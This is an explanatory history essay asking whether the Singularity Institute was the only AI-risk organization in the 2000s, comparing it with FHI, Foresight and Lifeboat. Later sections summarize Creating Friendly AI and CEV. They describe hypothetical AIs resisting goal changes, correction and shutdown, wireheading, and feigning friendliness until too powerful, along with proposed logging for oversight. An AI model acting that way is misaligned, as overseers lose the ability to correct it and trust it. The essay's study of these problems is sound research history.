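# Was the Singularity Institute the Only AI Risk Organization in the 2000s?

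## The four organizations and what counts as AI risk work

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was a small American nonprofit founded in 2000. It worked on machines more intelligent than people and on how to make them safe. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, the Foresight Institute in California and the Lifeboat Foundation in Nevada may also have worked on AI risk in the 2000s, though people often remember the Singularity Institute as the only organization that did. AI risk here means the danger that very capable future AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. It does not include biased software, lost jobs or weapons policy.

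Whether the Singularity Institute was alone depends a good deal on who is counting and why. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, once listed seven organizations that focus on global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of serious harm on a world scale. That list includes FHI, MIRI and the Lifeboat Foundation. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* has a narrower subject, and its summary of the years 2000 to 2012 includes the Singularity Institute, FHI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, but not Lifeboat. Foresight appears in neither place. The two sources differ because their compilers had different ideas of what they were listing.

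### The four organizations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 20-year-old AI researcher, and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in Atlanta in July 2000. On its tax forms through 2006, the institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By 2011 it instead described itself as dedicated to researching the risks of AI. The institute began very small. At first it operated mostly over the internet, with money from transhumanists and futurists, according to an old copy of its Wikipedia article, *Singularity Institute* (2011). Tyler Emerson became executive director only in March 2004, and the institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. The following winter, the investor Peter Thiel led a fundraising drive that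 matched donations up to $100,000.

In December 2012 the institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate organization. As part of the sale, it agreed to stop using a name so close to the buyer's. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January 2013. Some histories, including *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), date the change to 2012, the year of the sale. MIRI still operates and is based in Berkeley.

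The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005, after the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave the university more than £70 million. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a small part of that gift was enough to pay a few people for three years. FHI was set up to study big-picture questions about the future of civilization, and AI was one subject among several. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) recalls that he was one of only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, and its parting statement referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" from the Faculty of Philosophy, of which it was part.

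The Foresight Institute is much older than the other three. Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded it in 1986, according to its *About* page, to prepare for molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products atom by atom with molecular machines. From 2005 to 2009 it called itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute. Under that name, it aimed to "ensure the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology" through public education, research and policy work, according to CCNY Library's *Foresight Nanotech Institute*. It ran a website with news and technical papers, held conferences, and gave some supporters the title of Senior Associate, so its reach is hard to measure by head count. It is still active, and its calendar for autumn 2026 included a September event in San Francisco on AI for science and its Vision Weekend in November.

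Eric Klien, who ran a web hosting company, founded the Lifeboat Foundation in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. According to the foundation's *Advisory Board* page, he sold the company in October 2005 to work on the foundation full-time. Its early website focused mostly on the dangers of nanotechnology. In *Lifeboat Foundation overstating nanotech dangers*, reader Patrick Salsbury complained that the site presented "gray goo", a runaway mass of self-copying nanomachines, as inevitable and used this to argue for escape into space. The foundation's mission statement is broader and names genetic engineering, nanotechnology and "robotics/AI" as technologies open to misuse. According to KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006), the foundation launched four programs in August 2006 (BioShield, InfoShield, NanoShield and Space Habitats) and announced 11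 more.

The Lifeboat Foundation now counts more than 3,000 scientists, futurists and public figures on its advisory boards, a total built up since 2002, whereas FHI began with three researchers. Lifeboat's total is a poor guide to how much work anyone did, because an adviser has only agreed to lend a name and perhaps some advice. The foundation is still active, and in January 2026 its website presented programs on subjects from aging research to bunkers.

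### The ideas they shared

Most of the worry about advanced AI in this period goes back to an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design one better still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

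That proviso is the alarming part of the argument, and Good had seen the problem earlier. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Yet he also claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, in a line from the 1965 paper included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* writings. The belief that such a machine is dangerous has coexisted from the beginning with the belief that someone should build it quickly, which is one reason it can be difficult to say whether a given organization worked for AI or against its dangers.

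Bostrom calls what Good had in mind superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Burden and colleagues point out that the definition deliberately leaves open how such an intellect might be created. The "Singularity" in the institute's name refers to an event, and the word doesn't by itself imply danger. A passage from the institute's website, copied into the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), uses it for the moment when technology first creates an intelligence greater than the human kind, whether by improving the brain, by linking brains to computers or by AI.

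The Singularity Institute's term for the safety problem was Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI that has, and keeps, goals that are good for humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied the term to every AI that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including AI far beyond the human level. This scope rules out any safety measure that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, because such a measure would fail when the stakes were highest.

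The institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (KurzweilAI, 2001), uses the example of a car factory to explain how an AI's goals could go wrong even if nobody builds it to be hostile. Suppose an AI there has one absolute, final goal, which is to paint cars green, and the managers decide they want red cars instead. The AI can predict that if they change its goal, it will paint cars red. Its current goal makes that a worse outcome than painting them green, so it resists the change. The institute proposed building an AI that treats its goals like a belief about the color of the sky, as something it learned from people who may have been mistaken and who can correct it. The introduction estimates that this would take little effort compared with building the AI itself, an optimistic guess that was not based on any working system.

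This problem was later called alignment, though the term differs slightly in meaning from "Friendly AI". Burden and colleagues call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person or institution, or of humanity as a whole, while a Friendly AI has to be good for humanity. According to MIRI, "alignment" came into use more than a decade after the institute took up the subject, so a search for that word in documents from the 2000s will miss much of the work on the problem.

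An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) discussed the familiar danger of nuclear war alongside the prospects of nanotechnology and machine intelligence, which he saw as sources of both opportunity and risk. Global catastrophic risks are a wider class that also includes disasters from which humanity would recover. AI is only one of the risks in either category, so an organization can work entirely on existential risks and do almost nothing about AI.

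### The mailing lists

Many of the people involved knew one another before most of the organizations existed. They were transhumanists, who favor using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan, and in the 1990s they talked on email lists. The best-known list belonged to the Extropians, an online transhumanist community. Bostrom joined it that decade, and Ough notes that Sandberg, one of FHI's first hires, was also a member. Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins met there.

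The Singularity Institute more or less grew out of these lists. On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999) to the Extropians and two similar lists. The long document set out the technologies and resources needed to reach the Singularity and proposed an institution for the purpose. The institution existed within seven months. SL4, a list with a narrower focus, carried its first message on 6 February 2000. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a future technology is. Members discussed superintelligent AI and existential risks as well as transhumanism at large. The Extropians list stayed in use, and Yudkowsky (2002) announced new material on the institute's website there in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*.

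A well-known AI thinker's name on an organization's letterhead is weak evidence that it was an AI risk organization. The circle was so small that the same person could write for one group, advise another and speak at the conference of a third. If every group with such a name were counted, a handful of people could account for a long list of organizations.

### Three levels of involvement

It is more useful to ask what an organization did about AI risk. There are three levels at which it could be involved:

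1. It exists mainly to study or reduce AI risk, and has its own staff or budget for doing so. This makes it a dedicated AI risk organization.
2. It employs people who research AI risk among other subjects.
3. It lists AI as a danger, and hosts or endorses work that other people do.

The levels call for different evidence. For a dedicated organization, the evidence is its stated purpose, preferably from a legal document such as a tax form, and some sign that it spent its time and money on that purpose. A group that studies the dangers of advanced AI because it intends to build it is harder to classify, since safety might be most of its work without being its purpose. For an organization that employs researchers, the evidence is their papers and an estimate of how many concern AI. If listing AI as a danger in a mission statement or hosting a talk is enough, many organizations could qualify,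 and the claim that the Singularity Institute was the only one becomes harder to defend.

The answer also depends on the years. Neither FHI nor the Lifeboat Foundation existed in 2001. "The 2000s" may mean the calendar decade, which ended in 2009, or more loosely the whole period before the Singularity Institute changed its name in January 2013. The longer period includes the founding of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011 and, by Sandberg's account, the start of FHI's turn to AI as a primary research topic in January of that year. Purposes also changed during the decade, so the same organization may belong at one level in 2001 and at another in 2008.

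Whether FHI counts as an organization depends on the definition, because it was a unit inside a university. It had a name, a director, researchers and grants, which is as much as most small nonprofits have, but it was never independent. Sandberg recalls that outside faculty members sat on its appointment panels and that some candidates had to be people whose work those members could follow. According to Ough, the university froze FHI's hiring in late 2020. A strict definition that requires a separate legal body with its own board excludes FHI, however much its staff wrote about AI. FHI qualifies under a looser definition that requires only a named group with its own staff or budget, but so does any other university group that fits that description.

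## Three answers: the only one, the first of a few, or one of many

### The only one

Few people seem to have written outright that the Singularity Institute was "the only organization" working on AI risk in the 2000s. They usually made a weaker claim or a slightly different one. The closest to the full claim is probably a reader's 2010 comment on LessWrong, a community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays. The institute had posted a call there for summer volunteers, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, which described its work as "the world's most important task". When one reader asked for a defense of that description, another replied that anybody who thinks unfriendly AI could end humanity has to ask who else is tackling the problem "in even a semi-competent way".

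This commenter thought nobody was. They called everyone else in AI "a dilettante on this question" because AI researchers treated ethics as something to settle quickly before they got back to building machines that think. They also called the institute "woefully underresourced" and said it might not be ready in time. But they argued that a good outcome would be blind luck unless someone took responsibility for the problem, and that "no-one else comes close to doing that".

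This claim is about seriousness more than the number of organizations. The commenter allows that other people had thought about the dangers of AI, and denies only that they had given the problem the effort it needed. The commenter also compares the institute only with everyone else "in AI", which leaves out FHI, whose director was a philosopher. The commenter was a supporter arguing with a skeptic, so the comment is better evidence of what people around the institute believed than of what anyone else was doing.

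Yudkowsky drew the boundary of the field similarly. Another reader in that discussion pointed out that a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society of AI researchers, had considered worries about the Singularity and dismissed them. Yudkowsky had already responded to the panel elsewhere, calling its members "eminent scientists from outside the field that I work in" and saying he saw no evidence that they had made more than a "snap judgment". He may have been right about the panel, but placing leading AI researchers outside the field helps explain why it had hardly anyone in it.

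Similarly, the institute's 2011 fundraising appeal, signed by Louie, mentioned new academic books on machine ethics and robot ethics, along with military-funded research on lethal robots, but set them aside because they dealt with "limited AI applications". According to the appeal, the institute had worked on the problem of smarter-than-human AI "longer than anybody". This means that the institute started first, though a donor could easily take it to mean that nobody else was working on the problem.

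MIRI's present claim is also about being first, and it is carefully worded. MIRI describes itself as the "first organization" to promote the alignment of artificial superintelligence and to work on it "as a technical problem". The word "organization" excludes individuals such as Good, who had written about the danger decades earlier. "Technical" excludes philosophers who asked whether a superintelligence would be dangerous but did not try to design a safe one. MIRI claims only to have been "among the first" to recognize that superintelligence might be catastrophic. MIRI could have been first even if a second organization had taken up the problem a month later, so the claim doesn't imply that it was alone for long.

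Transformer's recent article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* comes closer to describing isolation. It traces modern alignment research to Yudkowsky's work and adds that AI safety "labored almost alone for close to a decade". But it is describing the whole field, and it counts Bostrom among the academics who took the field's ideas to a wider audience. It also suggests why the field stayed so small. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed this kind of work as "very fringe". That gave young researchers who wanted university careers good reason to avoid it.

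### The first of a few

In 2010 the institute itself said it was one of a few. "We aren't the only people tackling this, but the total set is frighteningly small", its staff wrote in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*. They argued that with so few people involved, a single volunteer might tip the balance. An emptier field would have strengthened that pitch, so their admission that there were others deserves some weight. However, they did not name the others, and "this" meant averting human extinction as well as shaping the Singularity, so some of them may have worked on dangers other than AI.

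In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a handbook chapter on charitable funding, Campos and Schiff call MIRI "one of the first organizations to work on AI extinction risks". They pair it with FHI, which they describe as the first large academic center devoted to the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks. They cite the two groups' influence. The groups wrote most of the important early articles and promoted terms that researchers still use, such as "corrigibility", which means that people can correct an AI or shut it down without it resisting. Yudkowsky also introduced the founders of DeepMind, an AI company started in 2010, to Peter Thiel, who became its first investor.

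The chapter is less reliable on dates. Campos and Schiff date FHI's founding to 2003, two years too early, and the publication of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to 2013 instead of 2014. "Large" also overstates the size of a center that began with a handful of staff.

The mistake about FHI's founding date matters because, according to the same chapter, the Singularity Institute turned to the dangers of AI only in 2005. Together, the two dates would mean that FHI was working on AI risk two years before the institute. If we correct FHI's date to 2005, both started in the same year, and by that chronology the institute was never a safety organization before FHI existed.

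Other accounts date the institute's turn differently. MIRI places it between 2000 and 2003, which would give the institute two to five years before FHI opened. Burden and colleagues consider the date unclear. They also say the institute was founded to build *safe* advanced AI, whereas MIRI now says the original goal was to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Whether the institute could ever have been the only one therefore depends partly on when a very small group of people changed their minds, and the histories disagree about that by up to five years.

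Burden and colleagues build their account of the 2000s around two people, Yudkowsky and Bostrom. They describe a period when thinking about AI risk moved from speculation toward more rigorous argument, with tools from decision theory and probability. Theirs is a history of ideas, so the choice of these two reflects a judgment about whose arguments proved important, not a full list of who was working on AI risk. Even so, they include a third person, Omohundro, whom they credit with the argument that an AI pursuing almost any goal will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help it achieve that goal. Bostrom then developed this into the idea he called instrumental convergence.

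Shorter histories leave out even that much. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says that AI safety "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky", then goes straight to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical agenda from 2016. A reader who knows the field only from summaries like this could reasonably conclude that only two people, and perhaps their two institutes, worked on AI risk in the 2000s.

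Not everyone gives the Singularity Institute first place. When FHI closed in 2024, 404 Media reported the news under the headline *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*. The article describes FHI as an organization focused on the existential risks of AI, which fits its later reputation better than the broad program it began with. FHI's own farewell, which the article quotes, is more modest. It lists AI alignment among a dozen or so ideas whose "germination" FHI "was involved" in, which is compatible with MIRI having worked on alignment first.

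### One of many

Critics of the AI safety movement tend to consider a wider group of people. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, argues that the Singularity Institute and FHI belonged to one transhumanist circle with a common program. She names five thinkers at its center in the mid-2000s: Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Robin Hanson, David Pearce and Aubrey de Grey, who wanted to cure aging. By the late 1990s, she writes, the Extropians' libertarian politics had become a liability for transhumanists who hoped to be taken seriously. Bostrom, Pearce, James Hughes and others responded by founding more respectable bodies, including the World Transhumanist Association (now Humanity+), the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and FHI. In a 2002 strategy document, Hughes advised transhumanists to win public support by focusing on the safety of new technologies.

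According to Gleiberman, this was largely a matter of presentation. Transhumanists kept their goals, including superintelligent AI, but began to talk about preventing disaster. Their program then passed to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each charitable dollar and that attracted very rich donors from the technology industry. The movement called it "longtermism", which she considers transhumanism "divested of its controversial origins".

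If she is right, the familiar story of one or two founding institutes may partly reflect which groups got funding, because groups that later attracted donors had successors with a reason to write their history, and the others were left out. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's own main funder. So at least one account that traces alignment to Yudkowsky comes from inside the network that inherited the field, though the article is quite critical of that network.

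In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues also trace the field to several groups rather than one. They argue that overlapping communities, forming since the early 2000s, merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Web forums, career advice and prize competitions hold it together, and large donations helped it grow, notably those from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX's charitable fund in 2022. They add that other communities also worry about AI, but the ones they mention are mostly concerned with harms that AI systems already cause, so they would not add to the number of AI risk organizations in the sense used here.

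A harsher version of the argument concerns ideology. *Whose Safety?* (2026) summarizes a 2024 paper in which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres connect the movement to seven overlapping sets of beliefs, from transhumanism to longtermism, and trace these to a second wave of eugenics. Taillandier's calmer account, *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), uses mainly American sources from the 1960s onward to study superintelligence as one transhumanist project alongside cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and nanotechnology. The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, came fairly late in that history.

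The ideas were widely shared. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) lists five writers who predicted between 1988 and 1999 that machines would overtake human intelligence early in the twenty-first century: Yudkowsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. But predicting superintelligence is not the same as working to make it safe. Burden and colleagues describe Kurzweil as much more optimistic than others about people's ability to control such machines. De Grey's cause was aging. People in this shared circle might have taken an interest in AI risk, but we would still need to know what each person or group did about it.

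The timing also counts against Gleiberman's account of the motive. Hughes gave his advice in 2002, but Yudkowsky had published *Creating Friendly AI* the year before, so the institute cannot have taken up safety because Hughes recommended it. Her better evidence is that the institute asked on its website in 2002, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" The good it meant was bringing about the Singularity, which it presented as a remedy for human problems generally. This suggests that the institute was still promoting the benefits of superintelligence while it worked on the dangers.

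### "Not university branches"

A 2011 LessWrong exchange shows how quickly the count can change. Kaj Sotala posted *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, a comparison to help him decide where to donate. One commenter used it to attack an earlier description of the Singularity Institute as "what currently appears to be the world's leading transhumanist organization", and asked people close to the institute to think before making such claims.

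The person who wrote the description replied that of course he knew about FHI. He had been "thinking of independent organizations, not university branches", and offered to clarify the wording. The critic accepted this. When asked what was still wrong with the claim, the critic answered that any ranking would depend on which measures people chose. Someone then proposed that there were two major transhumanist organizations. Another reader objected that this was true only of organizations concerned with existential risk, and said that a broader count had to include the SENS Foundation and the Methuselah Foundation, which both campaigned against aging. The critic then added Humanity+ and "the much maligned Lifeboat Foundation", found in "five minutes of Googling".

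The count in a single discussion rose from one organization to two, then four, then six, though nobody had discovered any new facts about what the organizations did. The discussion was about the leading *transhumanist* organization, not about who worked on AI risk, and two of the six were anti-aging charities. But the defense would work just as well for the claim about AI risk. Someone who says that the Singularity Institute was the only one, and is then reminded of FHI, can reply that they meant independent organizations. That reply is reasonable if independence was part of the claim from the start, but if they add it only after someone mentions FHI, they are changing the claim to save it.

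### Where the answers part

Independence is one of several conditions that a definition of an AI risk organization might include. Requiring technical work on superintelligence favors the Singularity Institute, because FHI's best-known contributions were philosophical. Requiring only a public concern about AI would include much of the transhumanist movement. People who give different answers may agree on nearly all the facts but disagree about which conditions matter.

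The first answer depends more than the others on which year is meant. Someone who accepts MIRI's dates could say that the institute was the only organization of its kind in 2004, without having to explain why Oxford doesn't count. They could not say the same of 2008, but people who remember the first half of the decade can easily assume the second half was the same.

The hardest disagreement to settle is over how much of a group's work has to be about AI. In the comments on *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, a Singularity Institute employee wrote that FHI covered "a much broader range of transhumanist topics", while the institute was "more focused on AI risks". That difference is enough for defenders of the first answer to exclude FHI. Defenders of the second would still count a few good researchers who spent part of their time on AI, particularly when hardly anyone else spent any. But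 the same standard has to apply to the Singularity Institute. The employee said it also focused on "the rationality skills needed to think correctly" about those risks, and listed a popular conference and a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction among its achievements.

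## The Singularity Institute's own record: from building AI to studying its dangers

### When the purpose changed

The Singularity Institute's founders wanted to bring about superintelligence soon. The institute became an AI risk organization only once they also treated superintelligence as a danger, and the histories differ on when that happened.

MIRI dates the change to between 2000 and 2003, and Campos and Schiff date it to 2005. The institute's official purpose changed several times, and Timelines Wiki records the wording:

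| Years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| From 2007 | "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" |
| 2010–2012 | To develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community for safe AGI, and improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology |
| From 2013 | To make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, through research and advice and, "as necessary", by building one |

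The 2007 change is smaller than it sounds, because the institute meant to produce a safe AI both before and after it. The 2010 wording is a clearer break, since it puts theory first and mentions human survival. But even the 2013 statement leaves open the option of building a superintelligence. The institute had not officially given up on building AI by the time it became MIRI, so we can't use such a decision to date its shift to studying AI's dangers.

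In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) writes that at sixteen he made a "huge philosophical blunder" about morality and concluded that a powerful enough self-improving AI would turn out well if he simply built it and let it go. He says he didn't admit there was a problem until he was twenty. He turned twenty in September 1999 and the institute opened the following July, so by this account he admitted the problem at about the time he founded the institute.

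That is a recollection from four years later, but the institute's early website partly supports it. The forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes a passage in which the institute asks whether "transhumans", here meaning minds beyond the human level, will be friendly to humanity. The institute answers yes "with respect to our proposed AI design", and adds that it would not exist if its members didn't believe this.

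Over the next few years, the institute seems to have come to see the problem as harder. In 2001 it had expected safety to take little effort. By 2004 Yudkowsky was calling the design of a goal framework that doesn't wipe out humanity "the hard part". He also warned that faster computers make it steadily easier to build a dangerous AI by trial and error, but help "not at all" with building a Friendly one.

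On this evidence 2005 is too late, since both of the institute's main early works on safety were out by then. That date may come from the move to California, when the institute made something of a new start. It seems reasonable to say that safety became a main subject of the institute's research in 2001 and had replaced speed as the priority by about 2003. The institute would then have been working on safety for two to four years before FHI opened, depending on which date is used.

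### Why building and safety were one project

The institute had an argument for building AI and studying its dangers at the same time. It held that somebody would eventually build a self-improving AI, because computers kept getting faster and the work required less and less skill. How that AI behaved would depend on the goals its designers gave it, so safety had to be part of the design. Once an AI had improved itself far past the human level, it might be too powerful for anyone to correct. If so, the best protection against a badly designed AI would be a well-designed one that reached that level first. In 2004, Yudkowsky described the plan as finding the money and the people, solving the technical problems and setting a superintelligence in motion before anyone else "throws something together".

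The institute had considered other ways to reduce the danger and mostly rejected them. In the table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky marked regulation and "relinquishment" (giving up the technology) with minus signs and selective support with a plus sign. Nine years later, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and colleagues, argued that a restrictive global treaty would be very hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give whoever had it. The institute's "primary approach" was therefore to promote AI with stable, benevolent motives. In February 2011 its staff told Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that their mission was ultimately "to ensure that FAI [Friendly AI] gets built before UFAI [unfriendly AI]".

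Any group that trusts its own design more than its rivals' designs can make this argument. If the group is wrong about its design, it has hurried toward the catastrophe it feared. But the argument explains how the institute could hold both aims without contradiction. Whether readers see its building plans as a safety measure or as those of an AI company without a product will depend on whether they accept the argument.

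### *Creating Friendly AI*: a goal the AI can be wrong about

*Creating Friendly AI* runs to about 280 pages, and the institute circulated several drafts for comment before releasing version 1.0 on 15 June 2001. Yudkowsky spends much of it on how an AI should hold its goals, and less on what the goals should be. He wanted a structure that would survive the programmers' mistakes, including mistakes about what is good.

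He distinguishes supergoals, which an AI pursues for their own sake, from subgoals, which it pursues as a means to other goals. Subgoals are easy to correct. If a household robot vacuums at night because it expects this to please its owner, and then learns that the noise keeps the owner awake, it loses nothing by stopping. A supergoal that the AI holds with certainty is much harder to change, as the example of the green cars showed. If an AI has three such supergoals and lets its programmers delete one, its future self will pursue only two of them, so blocking the change serves its present goals better.

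Yudkowsky's remedy is to make supergoals uncertain as well. Under what he calls "external reference semantics", the AI treats its description of Friendliness as a set of hypotheses about something outside itself, as a map describes a territory. He compares this with two worse designs:

- An AI might aim at whatever its memory holds under the label "Friendliness". It can then succeed by putting something easier under the label, a failure called wireheading.
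- An AI might aim at a fixed list, such as fulfilling requests and not violating people's wishes. It has no reason to cheat by changing the list, but for the same reason it will resist when the programmers try to improve it.

An AI with external reference aims at what the programmers were trying to describe when they wrote the list. Changing the list doesn't change that target, so the AI gains nothing by tampering with it. A correction from the programmers is useful because it is evidence about what the target is.

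Yudkowsky works through an example of how strong this evidence could be. The AI thinks an action is 90% likely to be Friendly, and it regards its programmers as good judges. If the action is Friendly, they will say so 80% of the time and will wrongly condemn it once in 10,000 times. If it is unFriendly, they will object 90% of the time and wrongly approve 1% of the time. Otherwise they say nothing. When the programmers approve, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the action is Friendly:

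(0.90 × 0.80) / (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.01) = 99.86%

When the programmers object to an action, the probability that it is unFriendly jumps from 10% to 99.90%, so one sentence from a programmer outweighs the AI's own confident estimate. Silence raises the probability that the action is Friendly to 95.24%, because these programmers are more likely to speak up about bad actions than good ones. Yudkowsky notes that he had not intended this.

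The AI also needs a reason to keep accepting correction from its programmers. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly (0.9 × 0.9), assuming no plan counts as Friendly if the description is wrong. In most decisions, the doubt about the description applies equally to every option and cancels out. It doesn't cancel out when one option is to stop the programmers from correcting the AI, because the AI would then lose its chance to find and fix errors in the description. An AI that wants to be Friendly, and knows it may be wrong about what that means, would therefore want to stay correctable even without a separate command to obey.

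Yudkowsky saw that this could fail. A number that a designer calls a probability may only measure how strongly the AI wants something. If some signal raises and lowers that number, the AI may end up pursuing the signal. The reasoning is also circular, since the AI trusts its programmers partly because they typed in that they are trustworthy. Yudkowsky called this circularity real but "not fatal".

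He illustrates the remaining dangers with four short scenes in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In the first scene, the AI's goal is fixed, so it ignores his protests. In the second, its higher goal is to make him satisfied with its goals, so it plans to rewire his brain. In the third, it accepts his correction, but it has already transformed the Midwest. Only the fourth AI asks before acting, because it has learned that a ten-second delay does much less harm than a mistake on that scale. An AI therefore needs to be cautious before anyone corrects it, as well as uncertain about its goals.

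The book also considers deliberate deception. An AI whose goals had gone wrong might realize it was at odds with its programmers and pretend to be Friendly until it was too powerful to stop. Yudkowsky proposed a "flight recorder" that would log every input with exact timing, so that programmers could reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. To stay hidden, the AI would have to fool both existing inspection tools and any that people might invent later. He admitted that the institute could not afford this. In a cheaper version, the AI would help build a system for writing summaries of its thoughts to a record it couldn't alter.

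Nobody tested any of these ideas on an AI of the kind the book describes, because none existed, and the basic problem remained unsolved. Burden and colleagues describe later work by Soares and others on an AI with an off switch. If the AI values being shut down too little, it resists. If it values shutdown too much, it provokes people into pressing the switch, and making it indifferent encourages it to take large risks. *Creating Friendly AI* is still strong evidence that the institute was doing safety research in 2001, because it identified a specific way an advanced AI could go wrong and proposed a mechanism to prevent it.

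The institute published its *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* on 14 June 2001, a day before version 1.0 of the book. The book supplied the background, and the guidelines gave recommendations for developing Friendly AI. They included design features that Yudkowsky thought might soon become necessary for "forward compatibility", so that an early system could grow into a safe advanced one. An organization that cared only about its own AI would have had little reason to publish such recommendations, since they are useful mainly to other people. Outside critics of the guidelines included the researcher Bill Hibbard, whose *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) argued that the institute had neglected politics.

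### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

*Creating Friendly AI* left open what an AI should take Friendliness to be. Yudkowsky returned to this question in May 2004 with a proposal he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He insisted that the question was not the most urgent problem, and compared arguing about it to planning the victory party before the revolution. A designer who couldn't make an AI keep any goal, he argued, would gain nothing from having picked a good one.

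The proposal starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him.

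An AI that followed CEV would work out the volition of every person alive, and it would have to go well beyond boxes. It would ask what each person would want under several conditions:

- *If they knew more.* This is the case of Fred and the diamond.
- *If they thought faster.* Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week of thought.
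- *If they were more the people they wished they were.* Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and with less hatred he would be horrified at the plan. His volition doesn't include the murder.
- *If they had grown up farther together.* People form their values partly through one another, so the AI should not model each of them as if they had spent their lives alone.

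The AI would also track how much to trust each result. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for unpredictability and "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The distance in the diamond example is short, because Fred would agree at once if someone told him where the diamond was.

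Then the AI would look for agreement among all these volitions. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

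In the last step, the result of CEV replaces CEV itself. Yudkowsky meant it as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what procedure humanity would prefer. The result might be a different AI, a constitution or no AI at all. If human wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop, visibly and safely. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

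CEV was an attempt to let humanity outgrow the morals of the AI's programmers, who were fallible. Yudkowsky expected that people asked to give an AI its morals would write down a few great principles. But human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and an AI that served ten of them perfectly would override the rest. It might keep everyone safe but take away their liberty. People's morals have also changed a great deal in a few centuries, so a list written in 2004 would preserve mistakes that the programmers could not see.

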